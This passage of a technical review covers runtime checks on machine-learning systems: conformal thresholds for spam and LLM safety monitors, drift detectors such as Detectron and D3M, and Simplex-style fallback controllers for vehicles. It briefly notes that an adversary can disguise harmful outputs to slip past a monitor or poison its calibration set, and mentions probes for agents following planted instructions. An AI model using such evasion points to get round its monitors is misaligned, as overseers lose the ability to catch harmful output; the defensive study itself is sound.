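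Sampling error probably explains little of Claude's 4%. A threshold that really flagged at most 1% of 1,705 validation emails would almost never flag 4% of the test emails. More likely, many legitimate emails shared the score at the cut-off, and only the standard rule counted them as alarms. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that a raw threshold in the right place would give the same decisions as the conformal one. The conformal method's advantage is finding that place without test labels.

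The method can't make a coarse score finer. With GPT-4o's scores, the false-alarm rate could be only 0.1% or 1.5%, so under a 1% limit the filter had to run at 0.1%, where it caught 56% of unwanted emails. Bista and colleagues say they would reject that scorer for this purpose. Sampling GPT-4o three times per email and averaging the answers gave 105 different scores and raised the catch rate to 73%, with 0.5% false alarms. Breaking ties at random gave a catch rate of 80%, but 17% of decisions depended on a random number, so the filter could treat the same email differently on different days.

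### Repeated looks at one output

A language model writes its answer in steps, and a check that runs at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each run has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n runs is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which Gao gives as 23% for 5 runs, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. Scores from successive steps are usually correlated, which makes the true chance lower, but it can't fall below 5%.

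Engineers can avoid this by calibrating on whole outputs. They record only the most suspicious score across all steps of each acceptable output, then apply the rank method to those scores. The limit then covers the entire output, however many steps it has.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this in a system called CRC Monitor. At every step, a second model (the verifier) estimates the probability that the output is safe so far. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a fixed threshold λ. To set λ, the researchers choose the largest value for which

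(nR + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where R is the share of the n acceptable calibration outputs that would set off an alarm at some step, and ε is the target. With 999 outputs and a 1% target, the formula allows nine false alarms, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%. This is the same threshold as before, since nine of 999 scores are above the 990th smallest.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduces a more general method, conformal risk control (CRC), which can limit the average of any bounded loss that never increases as the threshold becomes more cautious. For example, an engineer could use it to limit the average share of harmful passages that a check misses in long documents.

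The main alternative is Sadhuka and colleagues' e-valuator. At each step, it uses a small classifier to estimate how many times more likely the series of scores so far is for a failing output than for a successful one. It raises an alarm when this ratio is high enough.

Schirmer and colleagues compared the two on solutions to maths problems and on two collections of harmful text, FineHarm and Anthropic's Red Teaming conversations. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* gives approximate figures for a false-alarm target of 20%. The last two columns show how much of the output the large model had produced on average when a correct alarm occurred.

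| Outputs | Caught by CRC Monitor | Caught by e-valuator | Alarm point, CRC Monitor | Alarm point, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Maths, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The single threshold nearly matches the more complicated method on three of the four tests but does much worse on Red Teaming. Its earlier alarms there are hard to interpret because the average covers only the outputs each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches only blatant cases will seem fast.

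Sadhuka and colleagues had already tested a single threshold with a high-probability guarantee, and it did badly. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps of research, it caught 36% of failures at a 40% false-alarm target, while e-valuator caught 78%. The single threshold's actual false-alarm rate was 12%, well below the 40% allowed. The verifier was a language model that wrote its probabilities as text, so coarse scores may again have been the problem, as with GPT-4o's emails.

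The quality of the score seems to matter more than the choice between these two rules. The verifier for FineHarm was trained on examples from that dataset, while the one for Red Teaming was a general-purpose guard model. In another test, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the maths verifier with the probabilities that Mistral-7B assigned to its own words, which take almost no extra computation to obtain. At a false-alarm target of 30%, the catch rate fell from over 90% to about 50%.

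### When the guarantee lapses

A distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Bista and colleagues set a threshold for BERT using legitimate emails from Enron, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. The rate was 2.1% on legitimate emails from another collection. If the two distributions differ by at most ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), the false-alarm rate is at most α + ε, where α is the target rate. But engineers rarely know ε. They can watch for signs of a shift and recalibrate, but the guarantee doesn't hold in the meantime. They also have to recalibrate whenever they update the surrogate.

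Gao found a larger failure with a probe on an AI agent. The probe read the agent's activations just after it had received a planted instruction, and predicted whether the agent would carry it out. Gao treated ten attempts at the same task as one case. With a threshold certified for at most 10% false alarms, the probe gave false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases, or 19%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more would have been below 0.2%.

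An opponent can adapt by disguising harmful outputs so that they get low suspicion scores. The catch rate then falls sharply, but the false-alarm rate stays at 1%, as guaranteed, because the acceptable outputs haven't changed. An opponent who can slip examples into the calibration set can break the guarantee.

Even without a shift or an opponent, the false-alarm rate can be low on average but high for one group. Suppose 1% of acceptable outputs are in Basque, and the check flags all of them but no other acceptable outputs. The overall false-alarm rate is only 1%, but Basque speakers can't use the system. In Gao's agent test, one check had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall and 14% on tasks in the messaging app Slack, though this came from only two false alarms.

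Engineers can set a separate threshold for each group. Each group needs its own calibration set, with at least 99 examples for a 1% target, and the check has to know which group an output belongs to. Angelopoulos and Bates note that, without further assumptions, no method can give this kind of guarantee for every possible input separately.

### Missed errors

A limit on false alarms does not limit missed errors, because a check that never raises an alarm satisfies any such limit. One of Gao's probes ranked individual attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction.

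Schirmer and colleagues show that the same method can limit missed errors instead. The engineer calibrates on outputs known to be harmful and picks the least cautious threshold that keeps misses within the limit. With 99 harmful examples and a 10% limit, the check may miss up to nine of them. The method then doesn't limit the false-alarm rate, which was high in their maths test whenever the limit on misses was low.

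This guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which is harder to achieve with harmful outputs. In the example with one million outputs a day, most of the 99 harmful examples would come from user complaints or earlier checks. The harmful outputs that nobody noticed are probably harder to catch, so the real miss rate could be well above 10%.

An engineer can limit both false alarms and missed detections only if some threshold meets both limits. In the email test, no threshold on GPT-4o's single answers caught more than 56% of unwanted emails while keeping false alarms below 1%. Recalibrating won't help in such a case, because the surrogate doesn't separate unwanted emails from the rest well enough.

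## Can disagreement show that a deployed model has started to fail?

A surrogate too weak to judge single outputs can still show that the large model has become less accurate, because chance variation averages out over many inputs.

In the earlier example, the large model is right on 95% of inputs and the surrogate on 80%, their errors are independent, and they disagree 23% of the time. If the large model's accuracy falls to 85% and the surrogate's stays the same, the disagreement rate rises to 29%. On any one input, a disagreement is still more likely to be the surrogate's mistake (59%) than the large model's (41%). But over 1,000 inputs, an operator would expect about 230 disagreements before the drop, with a standard deviation of 13, and 290 after it. Chance alone would almost never produce 290. With only 50 inputs, the expected counts are 11.5 and 14.5, which are too close to tell apart.

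A higher disagreement rate doesn't show which model got worse. If the surrogate's accuracy fell to 70% while the large model's stayed at 95%, they would disagree on 32% of inputs.

False alarms add up over repeated tests of a deployed model, as they do over repeated checks of one output. If 5% of batches set off an alarm when nothing has changed, testing one batch a day gives a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, assuming the days are independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, which balances false alarms against the delay in detecting a real change.

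Small batches can cause many more false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that never changed. The population stability index, a common measure of change, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 inputs a day, about 12 days with 150, and fewer than 2 with 200. The index's standard threshold is the same for every batch size, although small batches vary more by chance.

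Even a correct alarm from such a measure shows only that the inputs have changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a shift doesn't show how it affects the model.

### Detectron

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, try to detect only the shifts that could do harm. Their test, Detectron, trains new classifiers to disagree with the deployed one:

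1. Collect a batch of new inputs, without labels.
2. Train a classifier of the same type as the deployed model to answer correctly on the original training data and to disagree with the deployed model on the new batch. With 50 new inputs, disagreeing on all of them counts for slightly less than one correct answer on the training data.
3. Set aside the inputs on which the two disagree, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Stop after five classifiers. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagreed.
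4. Do the same 100 times with batches of the same size from held-out original data. Raise an alarm if the new batch's rate is above the 95th percentile of these 100 rates.

How easily the new classifiers disagree indicates how far the training data determine the answers on the new inputs, whether or not the classifiers are right. Suppose a model learned to tell cows from camels using photos of cows in fields and camels in deserts. One classifier could look at the animal and another at the ground, and both would fit the training data. They disagree about a cow on a beach, and nothing in the training data shows which of them to trust. The deployed model might rely on either the animal or the ground. If the new photos instead show cows in greener fields, the two classifiers still agree, and the shift is probably harmless.

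A flexible classifier can eventually learn to disagree on anything. Ginsberg and colleagues found that after long training the disagreement rate approached 100% on both original and new data, leaving almost no difference to detect. They stop training early if accuracy on held-out original data drops by more than 5%.

Detectron's classifiers are as complex as the deployed model, so they are not simple surrogates. Training five of them for a small image network took about two minutes on one graphics processor. The operator also has to keep the training data, which privacy rules may forbid.

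### D3M

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces this retraining with random sampling. Its method, D3M (disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring), has three stages.

During training, the engineers give the deployed network a Bayesian last layer. This layer turns the network's features into a normal distribution for each class's score, where an ordinary last layer would produce a single number. The model's answer is the class with the highest average probability.

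To calibrate, the engineers draw a batch of held-out inputs from the original source. For each input, they draw 5,000 sets of scores, convert each set to probabilities and pick a label at random according to those probabilities. This gives 5,000 alternative sets of answers for the batch. They find the set of answers that differs most from the model's and record its disagreement rate. They repeat this for 1,000 batches to get 1,000 rates.

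During deployment, the monitor computes the same maximum for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if that maximum reaches the 90th percentile of the stored rates. This stage needs no labels, training data or retraining.

The sampling is a rough substitute for Detectron's search because it draws each input's label separately, so the 5,000 sets of labels are not really 5,000 rival classifiers. Their disagreement mostly reflects how uncertain the network is about the batch. Suppose each drawn label has a 10% chance of differing from the model's answer. In a batch of 50, the most extreme of the 5,000 sets will typically differ on about 14 inputs. If a shift doubles that chance to 20%, the most extreme set will differ on about 21, enough to raise an alarm. But if the network is confidently wrong on the new inputs, the drawn labels will match its answers and the monitor won't raise an alarm.

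### What the proofs cover

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M, which finds, among all classifiers of a given type that do well on the original data, the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. They prove these guarantees for yes/no questions, assuming that inputs are drawn independently and that the correct answer to each input has not changed.

If none of these classifiers disagrees with the deployed model more on the new inputs than on the old, the false-alarm rate is at most the target rate plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If the maximum disagreement is higher on the new inputs, the test will probably detect the shift if it has enough data. Halving the gap between the two maxima roughly quadruples the number of inputs the test needs.

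However, if the model was poorly trained, the maximum disagreement on the original inputs may already be as high as on the new ones. The chance of detecting a harmful shift is then about as low as the false-alarm rate, and collecting more inputs doesn't help.

The inference from disagreement to lost accuracy is weaker. The proof requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. But that distance is by definition the most any event's probability can change, so no real shift satisfies the condition. The limit on false alarms therefore applies when a shift doesn't increase the possible disagreement, which is a stricter requirement than unchanged accuracy.

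### Detection rates

Both groups tested their methods on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. One was from heart patients in Cleveland and Hungary to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. Another was from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photos. The third, in the Camelyon17 dataset, was from some hospitals' lymph-node slides to another hospital's. The table gives the share of shifted batches that triggered an alarm. The entropy version of Detectron measures how spread out the classifiers' combined probabilities are instead of counting disagreements.

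| Data | Inputs per batch | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 24% | 45% | 38% |
| Heart disease | 20 | 57% | 88% | 25% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 82% | 100% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 37% | 35% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 20 | 54% | 56% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97% | 97% | 89% |
| Camelyon17 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
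| Camelyon17 | 50 | 96% | 100% | 99% |

The comparison favours D3M because its false-alarm target was 10%, while Detectron's was 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also counted only runs whose false-alarm rate on original data was below 10%, and started new runs until ten qualified. They chose D3M's settings partly for high detection rates on shifts they knew to be harmful, which an operator can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. Results still varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart disease at 50 inputs. With 200 inputs, D3M detected at least 99% of shifted batches in all three datasets.

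When there are more than two classes, Detectron's training rewards a classifier for spreading probability evenly over all the answers the deployed model didn't give, although any one of them would count as a disagreement. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that this can miss the maximum disagreement. Their replacement loss penalises only the probability on the deployed model's answer. On a heart disease task with five severity levels and batches of ten inputs, it raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91.

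### Estimating accuracy instead

Detectron and D3M give a yes or no. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, estimate the accuracy itself. They run a detector of unfamiliar inputs beside an image network and count how often it flags an image. Since detectors make mistakes, they correct the count:

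share unfamiliar = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here both rates describe how often the detector flags images. If it flags 90% of unfamiliar images and 20% of familiar ones, and it flags 34% of recent images, then 20% of the recent images are unfamiliar. The network's overall accuracy is then estimated by averaging its accuracy on each kind, measured in advance, weighted by that kind's share of recent images. On one dataset, NICO++, the network was right on 94% of familiar images and about 25% of unfamiliar ones, so with 20% unfamiliar images its estimated accuracy would be about 80%.

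Across five datasets, the estimates were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points. When unfamiliar images were rare, the estimates were usually no better than assuming that accuracy hadn't changed, but when such images were common, the error was often a tenth or less of the error from that assumption.

Unlike D3M, this method needs labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs, and future unfamiliar inputs have to resemble those examples. A network that outlines polyps in colonoscopy images succeeded on 71%, 74% and 33% of images from three outside sources. An estimate based on either of the first two would be far too optimistic for the third. A weak detector also magnifies sampling error. For one dataset, the best detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar images) was only 61%, so the formula divides by 0.22, which multiplies any sampling error in the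 flagged share by about 4.5.

### Harmless shifts and silent failures

A model that recognises cows by their shape will be right about cows on beaches, but Detectron may still raise an alarm because another classifier could have learned to rely on the ground instead. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that such alarms could keep a model out of new settings and leave people there with worse care. Methods that use disagreement to put a lower limit on accuracy can similarly set that limit too low. *ODD* (2025) addresses this by discouraging disagreement where old and new inputs overlap.

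The best evidence that D3M ignores harmless shifts comes from records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tested it on later half-years up to 2021. The model's performance barely changed, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, while methods that measure only the distance between old and new data often raised one. When they instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test data, performance fell and all the methods detected it, so D3M's advantage here was in avoiding unnecessary alarms.

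Like the copy-based monitor in *STUDD*, Detectron and D3M miss harmful shifts in which the correct answers change but the inputs don't, for example when a new treatment halves the death rate among otherwise similar patients. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that no test without labels can detect such a shift. Detecting it requires checking at least a sample of outputs against the correct answers.

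The disagreeing models also depend on the model they check. In D3M, they share all of its features and differ only in the last layer. For neural networks, Detectron starts from the deployed model and trains it further on the same data. In a related test that estimates limits on a model's error, Marchant and colleagues add a single linear layer to the deployed model and keep its original weights frozen. If the features don't distinguish a tumour from a smudge on the slide, every last layer will give both the same answer. These methods can reveal cases where the training data leave the answer open, but the disagreeing models share errors that come from the deployed model's features.

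### Large language models

Researchers have hardly tried Detectron or D3M on large language models. The web page for *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* suggests using features from a small language model such as BERT to monitor text classification. It says that D3M does not yet work for classifiers that are prompted language models, because D3M needs a Bayesian last layer. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues leave language models to future work.

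An alarm for any change in the inputs would go off often. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that prompts differ significantly over time, between groups of users and between regions. Changed answers don't prove failure either, since some changes turn a wrong answer into a right one. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) therefore argues for testing how often answers get worse, not just how often they change. Checking whether an answer got worse requires labels.

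Agreement between language models can indicate how accurate they are on a group of inputs. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), three models inferred people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings, and the correlation between the models' agreement and their accuracy was 0.94. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found a similar relationship across many neural networks and datasets but did not claim that it always holds.

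Agreement can still be misleading because models can share errors. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models diagnosed students' difficulties in 100 items from maths tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus, so an operator who treated agreement as accuracy would have overrated all three.

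The method closest to a simple surrogate for this purpose is *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026), which estimates a language model's accuracy in each subject area from the probabilities the model assigns to its most likely next words. The estimates often tracked the true accuracy of nine models on ten science and maths benchmarks. On real conversations, where another language model's ratings stood in for correct answers, the correlation reached 0.91 at best, but the method did not work for every model. An operator would need labelled data to check whether it works for their model.

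## Where do rules and simple controllers work as checks?

Engineers can often check a vehicle's controller without knowing whether each output is correct. For example, a poor command to accelerate does no harm if the vehicle can recover from it. If the engineers know the physics well enough, they can write a rule that tests whether each command is recoverable before the vehicle carries it out, without labels or a batch of past inputs.

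### The Simplex design

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which comes from Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. As Crenshaw (2008) describes it, Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" proposed switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. The high-performance controller normally runs the system. It is complex and unverified, and may be a neural network. The high-assurance controller is much simpler, and engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe if it takes over in any of a set of states called the recoverable region. When the complex controller is about to take the system out of that region, the switching logic switches control to the simple one. This logic is therefore a surrogate check whose threshold is the edge of the recoverable region and whose alarm triggers a fallback.

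Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, compares this with sorting a list. An engineer can run a fast, unverified sorting program that can rearrange items but not change them, check in one pass that the output is in order, and use a slow, verified program if it isn't. A control command often has no such test of correctness, so Sha's switching logic rejects any command that might make the system unstable and accepts every other command without proof that it is correct. The logic has to check whether recovery would still be possible after the command, but it doesn't have to find the best action.

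Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha counts it as simple because engineers understand it well. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states that the secondary one can handle.

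*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a 2026 research agenda, recommends Simplex-style checks as a practical complement to testing when engineers cannot fully verify a system that contains neural networks.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller only brakes, at 5 m/s². The switching logic runs every 0.1 seconds, and between runs the complex controller can accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s².

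A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which is 40 m here. But if the switching logic waits until the gap is 40 m, it may act too late, because the car can get closer and faster before the next run. In the worst case:

distance covered in 0.1 s = 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m

speed after 0.1 s = 20 + 2 × 0.1 = 20.2 m/s

braking distance from 20.2 m/s = 20.2² / (2 × 5) = 40.80 m

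The car must therefore start braking if the gap is under about 42.8 m. At 43 m, the complex controller can still do anything within its limits for the next 0.1 seconds. Accelerating towards the obstacle is probably a bad idea, but the rule allows it because the car could still stop.

The threshold depends on how often the check runs. If it runs once per second, the same calculation gives 69.4 m. Engineers can also test the command that the complex controller proposes instead of assuming the worst one. If the controller proposes holding the current speed, the car needs only 42.0 m. At a gap of 42.5 m, the worst-case rule would raise a false alarm and override this harmless command.

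Such false alarms are common when the recoverable region is hard to compute. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) explain in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that verification methods usually underestimate this region to be safe, so the system switches more often than it needs to. Their method re-examines the state that would have followed the rejected command. If it can prove that the simple controller would have been safe there, it adds that state to the region, and the same command doesn't cause a switch next time.

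### What the guarantee assumes

The braking rule's arithmetic is correct, but its guarantee also depends on assumptions about the car, the road and the obstacle. The table shows what happens if one of these assumptions is wrong and the car starts braking at 20 m/s when its measured gap is 42.8 m.

| What differs from the assumptions | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| The road is slippery and the car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 12 m/s |
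| The brakes respond half a second late | 8.5 m/s |
| The sensor overestimates the gap by 5 m | 4.7 m/s |
| The obstacle is a vehicle approaching at 10 m/s | 22 m/s (closing speed) |

If the sensor misses the obstacle altogether, the check never brakes and the car may hit it at full speed.

Engineers can build in a margin by assuming weaker braking. If they assume only 3 m/s², the threshold rises to 70 m, but the car will then brake that early on dry roads too. The simple controller also has to be as reliable as the design assumes. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that many papers on Simplex assume a verified simple controller and correct switching logic. Without proof of both, a system has none of the guarantees the design is meant to provide.

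Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only what the rule describes. The braking rule, for example, doesn't cover whether the driver behind can stop. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Simplex-style checks on driving deal mainly with collisions, road boundaries and local manoeuvres. A car could pass these checks and still use too much of its energy or time budget to complete its route, so the paper proposes checking high-level commands for this problem too.

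### Neural Simplex: giving control back

In the original design, the complex controller stays disabled after a switch until someone re-enables it, so the car in the example would stop safely and then stay where it is. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that returns control to the neural network when it is safe to do so, and retrains the network while the simple controller has control. Retraining requires being able to change the network's weights, which the original design doesn't need because it treats the complex controller as a black box.

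In a test of the design, a simulated rover has to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The rover's top speed is 0.8 m/s and it brakes at up to 1.6 m/s², so it needs at most 0.2 m to stop. Adding a safety distance of 0.2 m and 1 cm for blind spots between sensors gives a threshold of 0.41 m at full speed. The simple controller takes over if the next command would bring the rover closer than that to an obstacle. The network gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the system from switching back and forth every few moments.

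In 10,000 runs, the simple controller had to take over in 456. The researchers then tested the network without the check, before and after the retraining that took place during those interventions:

| Outcome in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Retraining improved both safety and performance, but the network still made an unrecoverable move in 8 of 1,000 runs, so it still needs the check. Training and testing also used the same obstacle positions.

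If a check replaces a network's bad actions during training without penalizing them, the network may never learn to avoid them. In a separate test, Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum. When a network proposed an unrecoverable action, one training method replaced it with the simple controller's action and trained on the replacement. Another method kept the bad action as a training example and attached a large penalty. Networks trained by the first method took an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained by the second took none.

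Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, in which a network doses insulin for patients with type 1 diabetes. No controller can remove insulin after the pump has delivered it, so the simple controller can only turn the pump off. The check therefore simulates the patient's response with the pump off, and it must act even while blood sugar is normal if the insulin already in the body would later push it below 4 mmol/L. This protects only against low blood sugar, because turning the pump off does not correct high blood sugar. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, which triggered the check in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

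### Black-Box Simplex: an unverified fallback

Some systems have no simple controller that engineers can verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop this requirement and check each backup plan at runtime instead. At every step:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A second controller, also unverified, adds a series of commands that should follow it and bring the system to a state in which it can remain safely.
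3. The switching logic simulates the whole plan. If it is safe, the system stores the plan and carries out the first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

For the car in the braking example, a plan might be "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a stop". The system always has a plan that has already passed the check, so it stays safe even if both controllers fail. Mehmood and colleagues note that safety alone is trivial to achieve, since a check that rejects every new plan would be safe too. They therefore also prove that the check never overrides the complex controller if that controller's commands always leave a way to recover, the second controller always finds it, and the switching logic accepts every safe plan.

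The main test of Black-Box Simplex used simulated F-16 fighters flying towards one another from positions around a circle. The second controller was a set of neural networks that approximate a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, although the usual safety distance is 500 feet. Under Black-Box Simplex with a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the closest approach under Black-Box Simplex was 1,500.5 feet, and the networks alone were again unsafe.

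The check can also reduce unnecessary detours. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet, so they stayed closer to their direct routes.

A half-foot margin is enough only because the simulated aircraft behave as the check predicts. Real aircraft would need a larger margin for wind and errors in the model. In a separate test with seven simulated robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for such uncertainty by computing every position the robots might reach, which took about two milliseconds on a laptop. They acknowledge that the method requires an accurate model of the system and a computer fast enough to test each plan in time.

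### When perception is wrong

The braking rule needs the distance to the obstacle. In many self-driving systems, a neural network finds the obstacles, and if it misses a parked truck, the rule has no distance to compare with its threshold. The complex controller and the check then fail together, even if the rule has been proved correct, because both depend on the same network.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the car's system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the system kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them. The researchers caution that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes.

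Their remedy is a second obstacle detector simple enough to analyse. It uses lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, to find places where the measured points suddenly rise from the ground. It doesn't classify obstacles, because the car must avoid any solid object. The researchers prove how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. Engineers can use this result and the car's braking ability to work out a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. The car brakes if the simple detector finds an obstacle in its path that the network has missed.

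The proof needs a strict limit on how much the detector overestimates distance, because an overestimate may make the car brake too late. An underestimate makes the car brake too early and lose time.

The proof also requires the laser beams to return from the obstacle. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues say that haze cuts lidar range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. A lidar that reaches 75 m in clear air would reach 7.5 m in haze. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² could stop within that distance only if it were travelling at 8.7 m/s (31 km/h) or less, even with no delay in braking.

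Perception Simplex can also brake unnecessarily in clear weather. Its only response is a full stop, and it may brake for a car parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the check use the main system's lane detection. The car then brakes for obstacles in its own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. Safety standards normally forbid a check from using unverified outputs. The paper proves that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if lane detection works and lane and obstacle detection don't depend on each other. It also shows that the check must not use the output of any earlier stage that feeds the main obstacle detector, because a fault there could disable both that detector and the check.

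The paper counts two functions as independent as long as neither uses the other's output. But lane detection and obstacle detection use the same camera and lidar data, and the tested system performs both with one end-to-end network. Glare could plausibly disrupt both at once, and the guarantee excludes that case. Suppose both fail, a lane error causes an accident 10% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 80% of the time, and the lane error misleads the check half the time. By the paper's formulas, the chance of an accident is 82% with no check, 10% with Perception Simplex and 46% with the new design. The new design brakes less often in ordinary traffic but gives less protection when both functions fail.

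Both designs assume that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

### Learned monitors for perception

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that comparisons with other sensors work mainly for tasks with a geometric component. For example, a laser can confirm that something is in the road, but it can't read a speed-limit sign. For tasks such as classification, engineers usually have to train a monitor.

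Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, describe a runtime monitor for a road-sign classifier. They add artificial haze and blur to ordinary photos of German road signs. Five strengths of each effect, for example, give 25 combinations, and each combination is applied to the whole collection to make a degraded copy. They measure the classifier's accuracy on each copy and assign the copy a safety level. Accuracy above 90% might mean "normal operation" and below 20% "emergency stop". They then train a second model, the monitor, to predict the safety level from a single image. In use, the monitor receives the same camera images as the classifier.

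The monitor estimates how reliable the classifier is in the current conditions, not whether a particular answer is right. If the classifier is 91% accurate in light haze, all the light-haze images are labeled "normal operation", including the 9% that the classifier misreads. The monitor also learns only the kinds of degradation that the engineers thought to simulate, such as haze and blur, so it isn't trained to detect a sticker on a sign.

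Ferreira and colleagues' survey found that the evidence for learned monitors is hard to compare, because studies use different datasets and measures, and their results conflict. Many studies test whether a monitor recognises unfamiliar inputs rather than errors. An earlier benchmark tested such monitors on a classifier's actual errors, and most raised many false alarms and missed many errors.

The survey also argues for testing monitors inside the whole system, because the same kind of error can be trivial or fatal. Mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change how a car drives, while missing a pedestrian can kill someone. The severity also depends on speed and distance. In the braking example, briefly missing the obstacle is harmless at 200 m, but at 45 m the car has only about a tenth of a second before it must brake.

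One group of researchers therefore measures how much danger a monitor removes, how much remains and how much useful operation it prevents. In a simulated taxiing test that the survey cites, a combination of four monitors prevented every case where the network would have steered the aircraft off the runway. Such results depend on how realistic the simulator is, and situations arise on real roads and runways that its designers did not foresee.

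### Driving systems in commercial use

At the CES trade show in 2026, NVIDIA presented driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in which an end-to-end neural network does the core driving and a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and safety limits. The system is level 2, so a human driver has to supervise it. *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* (Soares) describes the same pairing for a planned robotaxi, where the classical software is meant to keep the vehicle "within safe boundaries". The arrangement resembles Simplex, but NVIDIA doesn't specify what those boundaries are, whether anyone has proved them safe, or whether the classical software detects obstacles independently of the neural network.

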